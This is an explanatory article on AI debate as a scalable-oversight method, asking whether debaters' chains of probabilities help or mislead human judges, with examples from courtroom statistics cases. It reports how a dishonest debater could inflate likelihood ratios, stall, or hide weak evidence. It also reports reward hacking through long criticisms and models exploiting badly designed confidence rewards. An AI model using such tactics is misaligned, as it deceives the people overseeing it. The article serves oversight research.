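# When explicit probability chains help or mislead human judges in AI debate

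## What are AI debate and explicit probability chains?

AI debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge is usually a person who knows less, or can compute less, than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to grade directly.

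A probability chain is an argument that states a number for each step or piece of evidence and multiplies the numbers to reach a conclusion. Forensic experts sometimes argue this way in court, and an AI debater could do the same. It would tell the judge that the evidence multiplies the odds of its answer by 60, for example, instead of saying that the evidence strongly favours that answer. We don't yet know whether this makes human judges more accurate or easier to mislead. No experiment appears to have compared debaters who argue in numbers with debaters who argue in words, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related fields.

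### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei start from how people can supervise a machine. For easy tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For some harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person can't do the task but can recognise a good result. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms might also be flawed, and so might the replies to them. Debate lets two equally capable systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that a person can judge.

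In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. This seems to rule out Bali, but Bali's advocate replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, only to follow each move. The debate also stays short because each side pursues only the line of argument it expects to win.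 Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's move can still watch two professionals play the game out and count the score.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and training should favour honesty. A mathematical result supports the proposal in an idealised case. With perfect debaters and a fast algorithm as the judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems such a judge could solve alone.

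Human judges are less dependable than algorithms, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as amplifying both their strengths and their weaknesses. Debate may help a judge reach answers far beyond their own ability if they can follow an argument and give up a bias once someone exposes it. If they cling to the bias, the debaters can exploit it, and the judge may end up worse off than without a debate.

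In the basic version of the original debate proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. This works badly when a case rests on several weak clues, because a weak clue is easy to attack even when it is genuine. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point as a number, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They wanted experiments before anyone relied on this, because "probabilistic arguments are often difficult for humans to judge".

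### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer with no opponent to object. The assigned answer is correct half the time. In the paper's experiments, the questions were about science fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges had not. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges in both conditions saw the same amount of argument per round.

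Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards whatever sounds true. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is, in effect, in a consultancy.

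Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat, because the judge hears only the wrong side in half of all cases. They add a judge who answers with no help, and an "open" consultancy in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead ask each judge for an answer both before and after the debate, in experiments with 507 human participants. Consultancy is still a useful comparison for probability chains because it would show how a string of numbers affects a judge when nobody challenges it.

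### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A probability runs from 0 to 1. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that a statement is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a probability.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

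likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | rival)

If a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and in 20% of people without it, the likelihood ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for choosing between the hypotheses, and a ratio below 1 counts against the first one. Bayes' rule gives the effect on belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

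The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

In this form each piece of evidence has a weight, positive or negative, and the judge's task is to add up the weights.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated person assigns a probability of 87% to each of a hundred statements, about 87 of them will be true. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A judge who says "50%" for every question with two equally likely answers is perfectly calibrated, but those probabilities don't help anyone choose between the answers.

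Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that rewarded judges for being both informative and calibrated. Each judge reported a probability for each answer and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct one, minus a small penalty for every extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who puts 87% on the correct answer scores about −0.2, and a judge who puts 13% on it scores about −2.9. People get their best average score under such a rule by reporting what they believe.

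### Conjunctive chains and evidence chains

In a conjunctive chain, every step must hold, so the debater multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a debater argues that a bridge will open by June. The steel has to arrive on time (90%), the crew has to finish on schedule once it has the steel (80%), and the inspectors have to approve the finished bridge (70%). The chance that all of this happens is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and adding a step can never raise the overall probability.

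An evidence chain multiplies the likelihood ratios of its items. If one item turns out to be worthless, its ratio becomes 1 and the other ratios don't change.

Take an online service that has crashed. One debater blames a software update and the other a hardware fault. Suppose that updates cause one in ten crashes of this sort and hardware faults cause the rest, so the prior odds for the update are 1 to 9. The first debater then offers three pieces of evidence:

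| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the update | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The crash began minutes after the update | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The error log names a file that the update changed | 5 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Servers without the update kept running | 3 | 60 to 9 | 87% |

The three ratios multiply to 60, so the posterior odds are 60 to 9, a probability of 60/69, or about 87%. In base-10 logarithms, the same calculation is −0.954 + 0.602 + 0.699 + 0.477 = 0.824, the logarithm of 60/9. The strongest item alone would give a probability of only 36%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis.

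Debaters also face different burdens in the two kinds of chain. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate mathematically, with each argument revealing one fact about the world. If the question is whether every item on a list is true, and they all are, the honest debater has to reveal the whole list, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. The wrong answer can therefore win if the debate has fewer rounds than the list has items.

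Debate works better in their model when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each debater presents its strongest items, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's final log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence presented for one side minus the weight presented for the other. If the debate stops before the evidence runs out, the judge's error is the difference between the weights of evidence the two sides had left to present.

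Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, worried that it follows one line of argument, while many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence together. They thought that a debater could summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, and that this would work perfectly where the parts combine by an operation as simple as addition. The logarithms of likelihood ratios combine by addition. However, the judge that Kovařík and Carey describe already knows how strongly each fact bears on the question and updates without error. A human judge in a technical dispute would often have to take those strengths (the 4, the 5 and the 3) from the debaters.

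### Accuracy and truth advantage

Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Truth advantage is how much better a debater scores when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Someone who wants a correct answer today cares mostly about accuracy, but someone training an AI system also has to care about truth advantage, because it gives the system its incentive to be honest.

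A judge can be highly accurate even when an AI gains nothing by arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever answer an AI chooses to give. Accuracy would be high on school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model they tried, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But a lie would have earned the same reward, so the truth advantage is zero. They define truth advantage as the natural logarithm of the judge's probability for the true answer when an AI argues for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the false answer when an AI argues for that. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from two separate conversations. In a debate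 between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript either way, so truth advantage measures only how well the judge does.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines one debater as more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of their matches, with each debater arguing both sides. This definition doesn't refer to the truth, so a style of argument can make a debater more persuasive without helping the judge.

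Suppose the honest side wins 70% of debates when both sides argue in words. One debater then switches to numbers, which raise its win rate by 10 percentage points whether its answer is true or false. It now wins 80% of the time with the true answer, up from 70%, and 40% with the false answer, up from 30%. The debater has become more persuasive, with an average win rate of 60%, but its truth advantage, the gap between those two win rates, is still 40 percentage points. The judge is also still right 70% of the time on average, 80% when the honest side has the numbers and 60% when the dishonest side has them. Training for wins would teach both debaters to use numbers anyway. If the two effects then cancelled, the judge would still be right 70% of the time but would have harder arguments to read.

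Something like this has happened with length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In early runs the critic's output grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. The judge was a language model, so the result isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that training can produce a winning style that has little to do with being right. Numbers might turn out differently if false ones are harder to defend against an informed opponent than true ones. Persuasiveness and truth advantage could then rise together, as Khan and colleagues found for more persuasive debaters in general.

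### The comparison with courts

OpenAI likened AI debate to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. Jurors are lay people who decide between opposed parties, and they sometimes hear experts state findings as probabilities or likelihood ratios. The human judge in an AI debate therefore resembles a juror more than a courtroom judge, who rules on questions of law. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* adds that trials are meant to find the truth more than parliamentary or electoral debates are, and that they place more limits on what the debaters may do.

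Those limits are also a reason for caution. Evidence law admits most evidence by default but makes many exceptions, often because the people deciding the facts are fallible. Before a number reaches a jury, the other side's lawyers may have challenged it and the court may have ruled it admissible. The basic debate game has an opponent but no such filter. Expert witnesses also testify under oath and can damage their careers by testifying badly.

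Training is probably the largest difference between AI debaters and expert witnesses. AI debaters learn by arguing thousands of cases against copies of themselves and keeping whatever wins, which no expert witness has done. Courtroom research can therefore show how lay people understand a likelihood ratio calculated in good faith, but it tells us much less about how they would cope with ratios from a system trained to persuade them.

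## What could a judge gain from debaters' numbers, and how reliable are those numbers?

A debater's numbers could help even a judge who doesn't fully believe them. With the case split into parts, each with its own number, the judge can see which part the opponent rejects, examine that part alone, and check that the parts support the conclusion. But this leads to the right answer only if the debate brings out enough of the evidence and the numbers at least loosely reflect what the debater has reason to believe.

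### What numbers could show a judge

In the example of the crashed online service, the first debater multiplied likelihood ratios of 4, 5 and 3 and arrived at a probability of 87% that a software update was to blame. The 5 was for an error log that included the name of a file the update changed. Suppose this ratio comes from two figures: that file appears in the log in 50% of crashes caused by updates and 10% of crashes caused by hardware faults. The opponent, who blames the hardware, accepts the other two ratios but says the 10% should be 40%. The ratio then falls to 1.25, and the probability that the update was to blame falls to 63%. The judge now knows that the debaters disagree about how often the file appears in the log after a hardware fault, and that counting those cases would settle it.

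The judge can also work out how much the dispute matters. If the log is worthless, its ratio is 1, and the rest of the evidence still leaves the update at 57%, so the opponent can't win just by discrediting the log. If both sides had argued without numbers, the judge might have spent the whole debate on the log.

Judges can also use numbers to spot inconsistencies. Suppose a debater concedes that updates seldom cause such crashes, but says that two strong clues point to this one and that it is therefore almost certainly the cause. If the debater gives prior odds of 1 to 9 and likelihood ratios of 4 and 5, the probability is only 69%, and a debater who had announced 95% would have to explain a gap that the verbal argument hides. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) describes a similar check for language models, which compares how far a model's odds move after new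 evidence with how far its own likelihoods imply they should move. A judge could do this with a calculator. Passing the check proves little, however, because a debater can choose false numbers that multiply correctly.

Some of the best evidence that separate numbers can improve a conclusion comes from forecasting. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions from a fixed set of evidence. The model looks at one item at a time and rates how well it supports each possible answer. Ordinary code then converts the ratings into likelihoods and combines them with a prior by Bayes' rule. Compared with having a model read everything and give a forecast, this raised accuracy by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points across the five models tested. On a smaller set of questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 18 points to 9. A user can also delete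 one item and see how the forecast changes.

When Chen and colleagues removed the prior in a follow-up test, the gap grew to 21 points, which was worse than letting the model read everything at once. A debater who lists ratios but leaves out the base rate could mislead a judge in the same way. Halving or doubling the strength of all the likelihoods made little difference, which suggests that the ratings can be rough as long as they aren't biased towards one answer. A debater's ratings probably would be biased, though. The models in this experiment had no side to defend, and no human judge had to follow the calculation.

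### Debate with independent evidence

Debaters also choose which evidence the judge sees. Kovařík and Carey model the effect of this choice mathematically. In their model, the weights of independent facts add up, and each debater presents the strongest facts on its side, up to a limit of N arguments. Neither debater lies about the facts, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. A debater that runs out of helpful facts uses irrelevant ones, which have a likelihood ratio of 1.

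The judge can end up with the wrong answer even though every fact is true. Suppose that the prior odds are even and that eleven independent items bear on the question. Ten of them favour the truth with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, and one favours the falsehood with a ratio of 8. Ten 2s multiply to 1,024, and dividing by 8 gives 128, so all the evidence together favours the truth by 128 to 1. What the judge concludes depends on how long the debate lasts:

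| Arguments per side | Evidence for the truth | Evidence for the falsehood | Judge's odds for the truth | Probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 128 to 1 | 99% |

If each side makes one argument, a judge who takes the revealed evidence at face value ends up favoring the falsehood by 4 to 1. With three arguments a side the judge is evenly split, and with four the judge favors the truth by 2 to 1. In general, when the prior odds are even and each side makes N arguments, the judge favors the truth if the N strongest items for it outweigh the N strongest against it. A case that rests on many weak clues therefore needs a longer debate than one that rests on a single strong clue.

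The judge in this model ignores how debaters select their evidence, and a more suspicious judge might do better. In the second round, the advocate of the falsehood drops from an item with a ratio of 8 to one with a ratio of 1, while the advocate of the truth keeps presenting items with a ratio of 2. This suggests that only one side has run out of evidence, and the judge could ask for more rounds. Numbers make the drop easy to see, but they also give the advocate of the falsehood a reason to hide it by claiming a ratio of 2 for an irrelevant item. That advocate could also exaggerate the strong item. If the judge accepted a ratio of 64 for it instead of 8, the advocate of the truth would need seven arguments to take the lead, rather than four.

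Kovařík and Carey also show how a judge can sometimes stop early. Debaters in their model can play their strongest arguments first, so no later argument will weigh more than the last one from the same side. Suppose the example allows two arguments a side. After one each, the odds are 4 to 1 against the true answer. The next argument for it can at most double its odds, which would still leave them at 2 to 1 against. The judge can therefore stop after the first two arguments without changing the outcome, which in this case is wrong.

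### When the truth wins

In the model, if one debater can reveal every fact a question depends on, the honest debater can do so and wins, whether or not the facts are independent. If the question depends on even one more fact than a debater can reveal, the result can be as wrong as possible. The honest debater's trouble with long lists is one example.

Questions about whether a total is odd or even are another example. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether an odd number of a building's switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. The probability stays at 50% until the judge has heard about the last switch. Each switch has a likelihood ratio of 1 on its own, even though the switches together settle the question. A debater therefore couldn't present this case as a string of separate ratios.

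A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing problems that look fatal to the other side's case. The honest debater has to spend one or more rounds on each problem, showing that a further fact solves it. With enough of these problems, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the honest debater's main evidence.

Shorter debates can work when a few facts matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey prove that the judge's error shrinks steadily as rounds are added if each fact can have at most half the influence of the one before it. The ten equal clues in the example are far from this pattern.

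They also suggest that if changing who speaks first would change the result a lot, the debate is probably doing badly at finding the truth. But when the evidence is independent, the order of speaking makes no difference, so this test would not detect the error in the example's one-argument debate, where the judge ends at 20% instead of 99%.

The model assumes that a fact has the same effect on the judge however a debater words it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how people interpret it, so a human judge might need protection from true numbers framed misleadingly as well as from false ones.

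### How sure debaters are of winning

A human judge who takes ratios from the debaters depends on how well they assess evidence, and language models seem to be poor at assessing their own side of a debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on six policy motions adapted from a school debating championship. They used ten models:

- GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI
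- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic
- Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google
- DeepSeek Chat and a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 from DeepSeek
- Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba

Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model that gave it privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100% and average 50%, even if one model is much stronger.

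On average, debaters gave themselves a 72.9% chance of winning after the opening speeches, when neither side had seen the other's case. That rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Prasad and Nguyen had trouble establishing who had won, because their AI judges often disagreed with one another. But the finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on those verdicts, since the two sides' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%.

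A model might start out confident because it expects a weaker opponent. To test this, Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their opponents were equally capable. Average confidence still rose over the debate, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they also told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Showing the bets to both sides instead of keeping them private made little difference. Confidence rose less, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when a prompt asked each model to consider why its opponent might win.

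*CRAwDAD* (2025) found similar behaviour when two models debated questions about cause and effect. Neither model ever stated a confidence below 60%, and confidence didn't fall when a model had to defend its answer. A model that changed its mind usually became much more confident in the new answer. The exchange of arguments was still useful despite these poor numbers, because the debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

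These results don't directly show how accurate a debater's likelihood ratios would be. Policy motions have no agreed correct answer, and a model could misjudge its chance of winning while giving a fair ratio for a particular piece of evidence. The models that Prasad and Nguyen used are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

### How well models state probabilities

Tests on questions with known answers better indicate how reliable the numbers might be. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

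Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it answered 55% of the questions correctly. A judge therefore can't assume that a model with useful knowledge will also state useful probabilities.

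Recent models still differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested leading models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three runs per question. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's average confidence on such answers was 93.5% and its accuracy was 88.9%. The study was small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the models were probably somewhat less overconfident than they appear.

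A judge who knew about GPT-5.6-sol's bias could subtract 16 points from each probability. But the probabilities would still be nearly the same for every answer, so the judge couldn't tell which answers were wrong. To help a judge choose between two arguments, the numbers also have to be lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this property, called discrimination, separately from calibration.

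Long tasks seem to make overconfidence worse. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that AI agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77% but succeeded only 31% of the time. Their confidence fell to 65% by the end. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a computer task before starting it, and all of them overestimated, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Debaters may be similarly overconfident about arguments with many steps.

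*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares numbers with words more directly. In situations where a language model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. The experiment involved no debate or human judge, but it suggests that asking a debater for a number could make the debater sound more certain without giving it any more evidence.

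A model that states poor probabilities may still have better information internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but the confidence the models stated was almost unrelated to it. Systems built for forecasting can state very good probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the accuracy of several AI systems is now statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison grows less reliable with time. A forecasting leaderboard also measures a quite different skill from winning a debate.

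### Rewards for winning and rewards for accuracy

Suppose a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a debater wins 55% of its debates when it states 2, 65% when it states 10, and only 40% when it states 1,000, because the judge finds that claim absurd. Rewarding wins would train the debater to state 10. The number most likely to win is the one that moves the judge furthest without the judge or the opponent discrediting it, and it needn't be close to what the debater believes.

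Some evidence suggests that stating higher confidence helps a debater win, at least among AI models. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that when two debating models disagreed, which one had stated higher confidence strongly influenced the final answer. Those models were trying to agree on an answer and had no human judge, so the effect on people may differ in size. If people also gave more credit to the more confident side, debaters would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

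Rewarding debaters for stating probabilities close to the judge's final belief wouldn't solve this. Kovařík and Carey's debaters receive this kind of reward. In the example with one argument a side, both debaters do best by predicting the judge's belief and giving the truth a probability of 20%, although they know that all the evidence together supports 99%.

A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic one that Michael and colleagues used for their judges, instead pays according to what turns out to be true, so that honesty pays best on average. The Brier score also works this way if the payment is higher for a lower score. Suppose a debater believes that its answer has a probability p of being right, but states q. Its expected score is:

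p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The debater controls only (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. If it believes a claim is 70% likely and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports 95% instead, its expected score rises to about 0.27, which is worse, even if nobody notices the exaggeration.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training a language model. Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses nothing by guessing with great confidence. The paper subtracts the Brier score from that reward. If the model honestly states a confidence of p, it can then expect a reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Because p² is highest for the answer most likely to be right, the model has no reason to give up accuracy for better calibration.

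Some scoring rules can give a model a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. Suppose the reward adds the logarithmic score of the model's stated confidence to 1 point for a correct answer. A model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and states 60% confidence, can expect 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models learn to exploit some badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

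In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the Brier term improved calibration. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.37 after training only for correct answers and 0.03 with the Brier term added. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.46 without the term and 0.21 with it. The original model's error on those sets was 0.40, so training only for correct answers had made its probabilities less reliable there.

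*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses a similar approach to train debating models to state calibrated confidence. However, these models cooperate to find the right answer. A model that has to defend an assigned answer would face a conflict between the reward for calibration and the reward for winning. If it stated that its answer had only a 20% chance of being right, it might score well for calibration but lose the debate. The result would depend on the size of each reward and on whether the judge saw the probability.

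A scoring rule also needs a known answer. People want AI debate mainly for questions whose answers they don't know, so trainers would have to score debaters on questions they can check and hope that the habit carries over to the others. The results on unfamiliar questions suggest that it partly does. Prover-estimator debate, in which one AI assigns probabilities to another's subclaims, is designed to build suitable rewards into the debate itself.

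Individual likelihood ratios are harder to score than final answers. Learning that the update crashed the service would help to grade the debater's 87%, but it wouldn't show whether each ratio was right, because ratios of 2 and 10 give the same product as ratios of 4 and 5. To grade the 5 for the error log, a trainer would need records of many past crashes with known causes, and a judge who had those records could calculate the ratio without asking the debater.

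## How can a chain of plausible numbers reach a false conclusion?

Every likelihood ratio in a chain can be accurate on its own while the product is far too high. Debaters may count the same evidence twice, treat connected facts as independent, leave out alternatives, or make small errors in the same direction at every step. Each number can still look reasonable, so a judge who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

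### Evidence counted twice

In the example of the crashed online service, the three likelihood ratios were 4, 5 and 3. The 5 was for the error log, and the 3 was for the fact that servers without the update kept running.

Suppose nobody had actually looked at those other servers. An engineer read the log, saw the name of the changed file, and assumed that servers without the update must be fine. The third item is then just the second in different words. A judge who already knows about the log learns nothing from it, so its ratio should be 1:

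1/9 × 4 × 5 × 1 = 20/9

The product falls from 60 to 20 and the probability from 87% to about 69%.

Evidence can also overlap partially. The general rule is that each ratio has to take account of the evidence before it:

LR(first and second items) = LR(first) × LR(second, given the first)

Suppose someone did check the other servers, and that they keep running in 60% of crashes caused by updates and 20% of crashes caused by hardware faults, which gives the ratio of 3. But if the figures are 75% and 50% among crashes in which the log names a changed file, the third item multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The product is then 30 and the probability is 77%.

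Repetition can also make a verbal argument more persuasive, but in a probability chain its effect has a definite size. A debater who persuaded the judge to count the log three times, under three descriptions, would multiply the odds by 125 instead of 5. The opponent's best defence is probably to ask where each item came from.

### Traits multiplied in People v. Collins

In a 1964 robbery trial, a California prosecutor multiplied the probabilities of connected traits. According to the California Supreme Court's *People v. Collins* (1968), someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde woman running away and a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description, but the victim couldn't identify either of them.

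The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule for independent events, then supplied the probabilities himself. An encyclopedia article, CHISE's *People v. Collins*, lists them:

| Trait | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
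| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six, multiplied | 1 in 12 million |

The prosecutor called these estimates conservative, and the jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm Collins appealed, and the California Supreme Court reversed his conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures, and the instructor had said he couldn't give a probability even for a yellow car. No one had shown that the traits were independent, either. The judges pointed out that most men with beards may also have moustaches. If 90% of them do, 9% of men have both, not the 2.5% from multiplying 1/10 by 1/4. That correction alone changes the result from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3.3 million.

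Even if the product had been accurate, it would only have given the chance that a random couple had these traits. The prosecutor treated it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. In an appendix, the court accepted the 1 in 12 million and asked how likely it was that a second couple in the area also matched. With 12 million possible couples, the expected number of matches is one. The chance of no match is about 37%, of exactly one match 37%, and of two or more 26%. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so there was at least one match, and the chance of another was 26/63, or just over 40%.

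That figure depends on the number of couples, which the court conceded nobody could determine. With 4 million couples, the same calculation gives about 16%, which is still far too high to support the near-certainty the prosecutor claimed.

The judges thought a defence lawyer without mathematical training had little hope of answering the calculation. An AI debater would probably notice that many men with beards also have moustaches, but it would still have to get a human judge to understand why this matters.

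### A squared probability in the Sally Clark case

At the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor, a prosecution expert started with a figure from a large study, and his main mistake was to square it. A jury convicted Clark in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) quotes the testimony of the expert, Professor Roy Meadow. The study had found that about 1 baby in 8,543 died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) in families without certain risk factors, such as a smoker in the household. Meadow squared 8,543 to get a chance of 1 in 73 million that two babies in such a family would die this way. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years in a row.

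Squaring is correct only if one baby's death tells us nothing about the other's risk. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, thought it hard to rule out a figure of 1 in a million, or an even higher chance. If the 1 in 8,543 is right for the first baby, the combined figure reaches 1 in a million when the second baby's risk is 1 in 117:

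1/8,543 × 1/117 ≈ 1/1,000,000

Meadow also told the jury that two such deaths would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. But an officer of the Foundation for the Study of Infant Death, quoted in The Lawyer's *The numbers game*, said the foundation encountered at least one family with two infant deaths every year. Those families weren't all low-risk, and the deaths may not all have been SIDS, so this count doesn't directly test Meadow's figure. Meadow's calculation had a similar mismatch, because he applied a rate for low-risk families to all births in Great Britain.

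A defence expert who had helped edit the study told the jury that squaring the figure was an oversimplification, and the trial judge warned jurors not to convict on statistics. The Court of Appeal still suspected that the squared figure had a major effect on them. Nobody can know whether it did, but the case suggests that an AI debater might correctly rebut a striking number and still lose.

Clark's first appeal failed in 2000, although the judges accepted that the statistic was no help in deciding whether the deaths were natural. A second appeal succeeded in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results suggesting that one of the boys might have died of a bacterial infection. The judges added that the statistic would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

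### Alternatives left out

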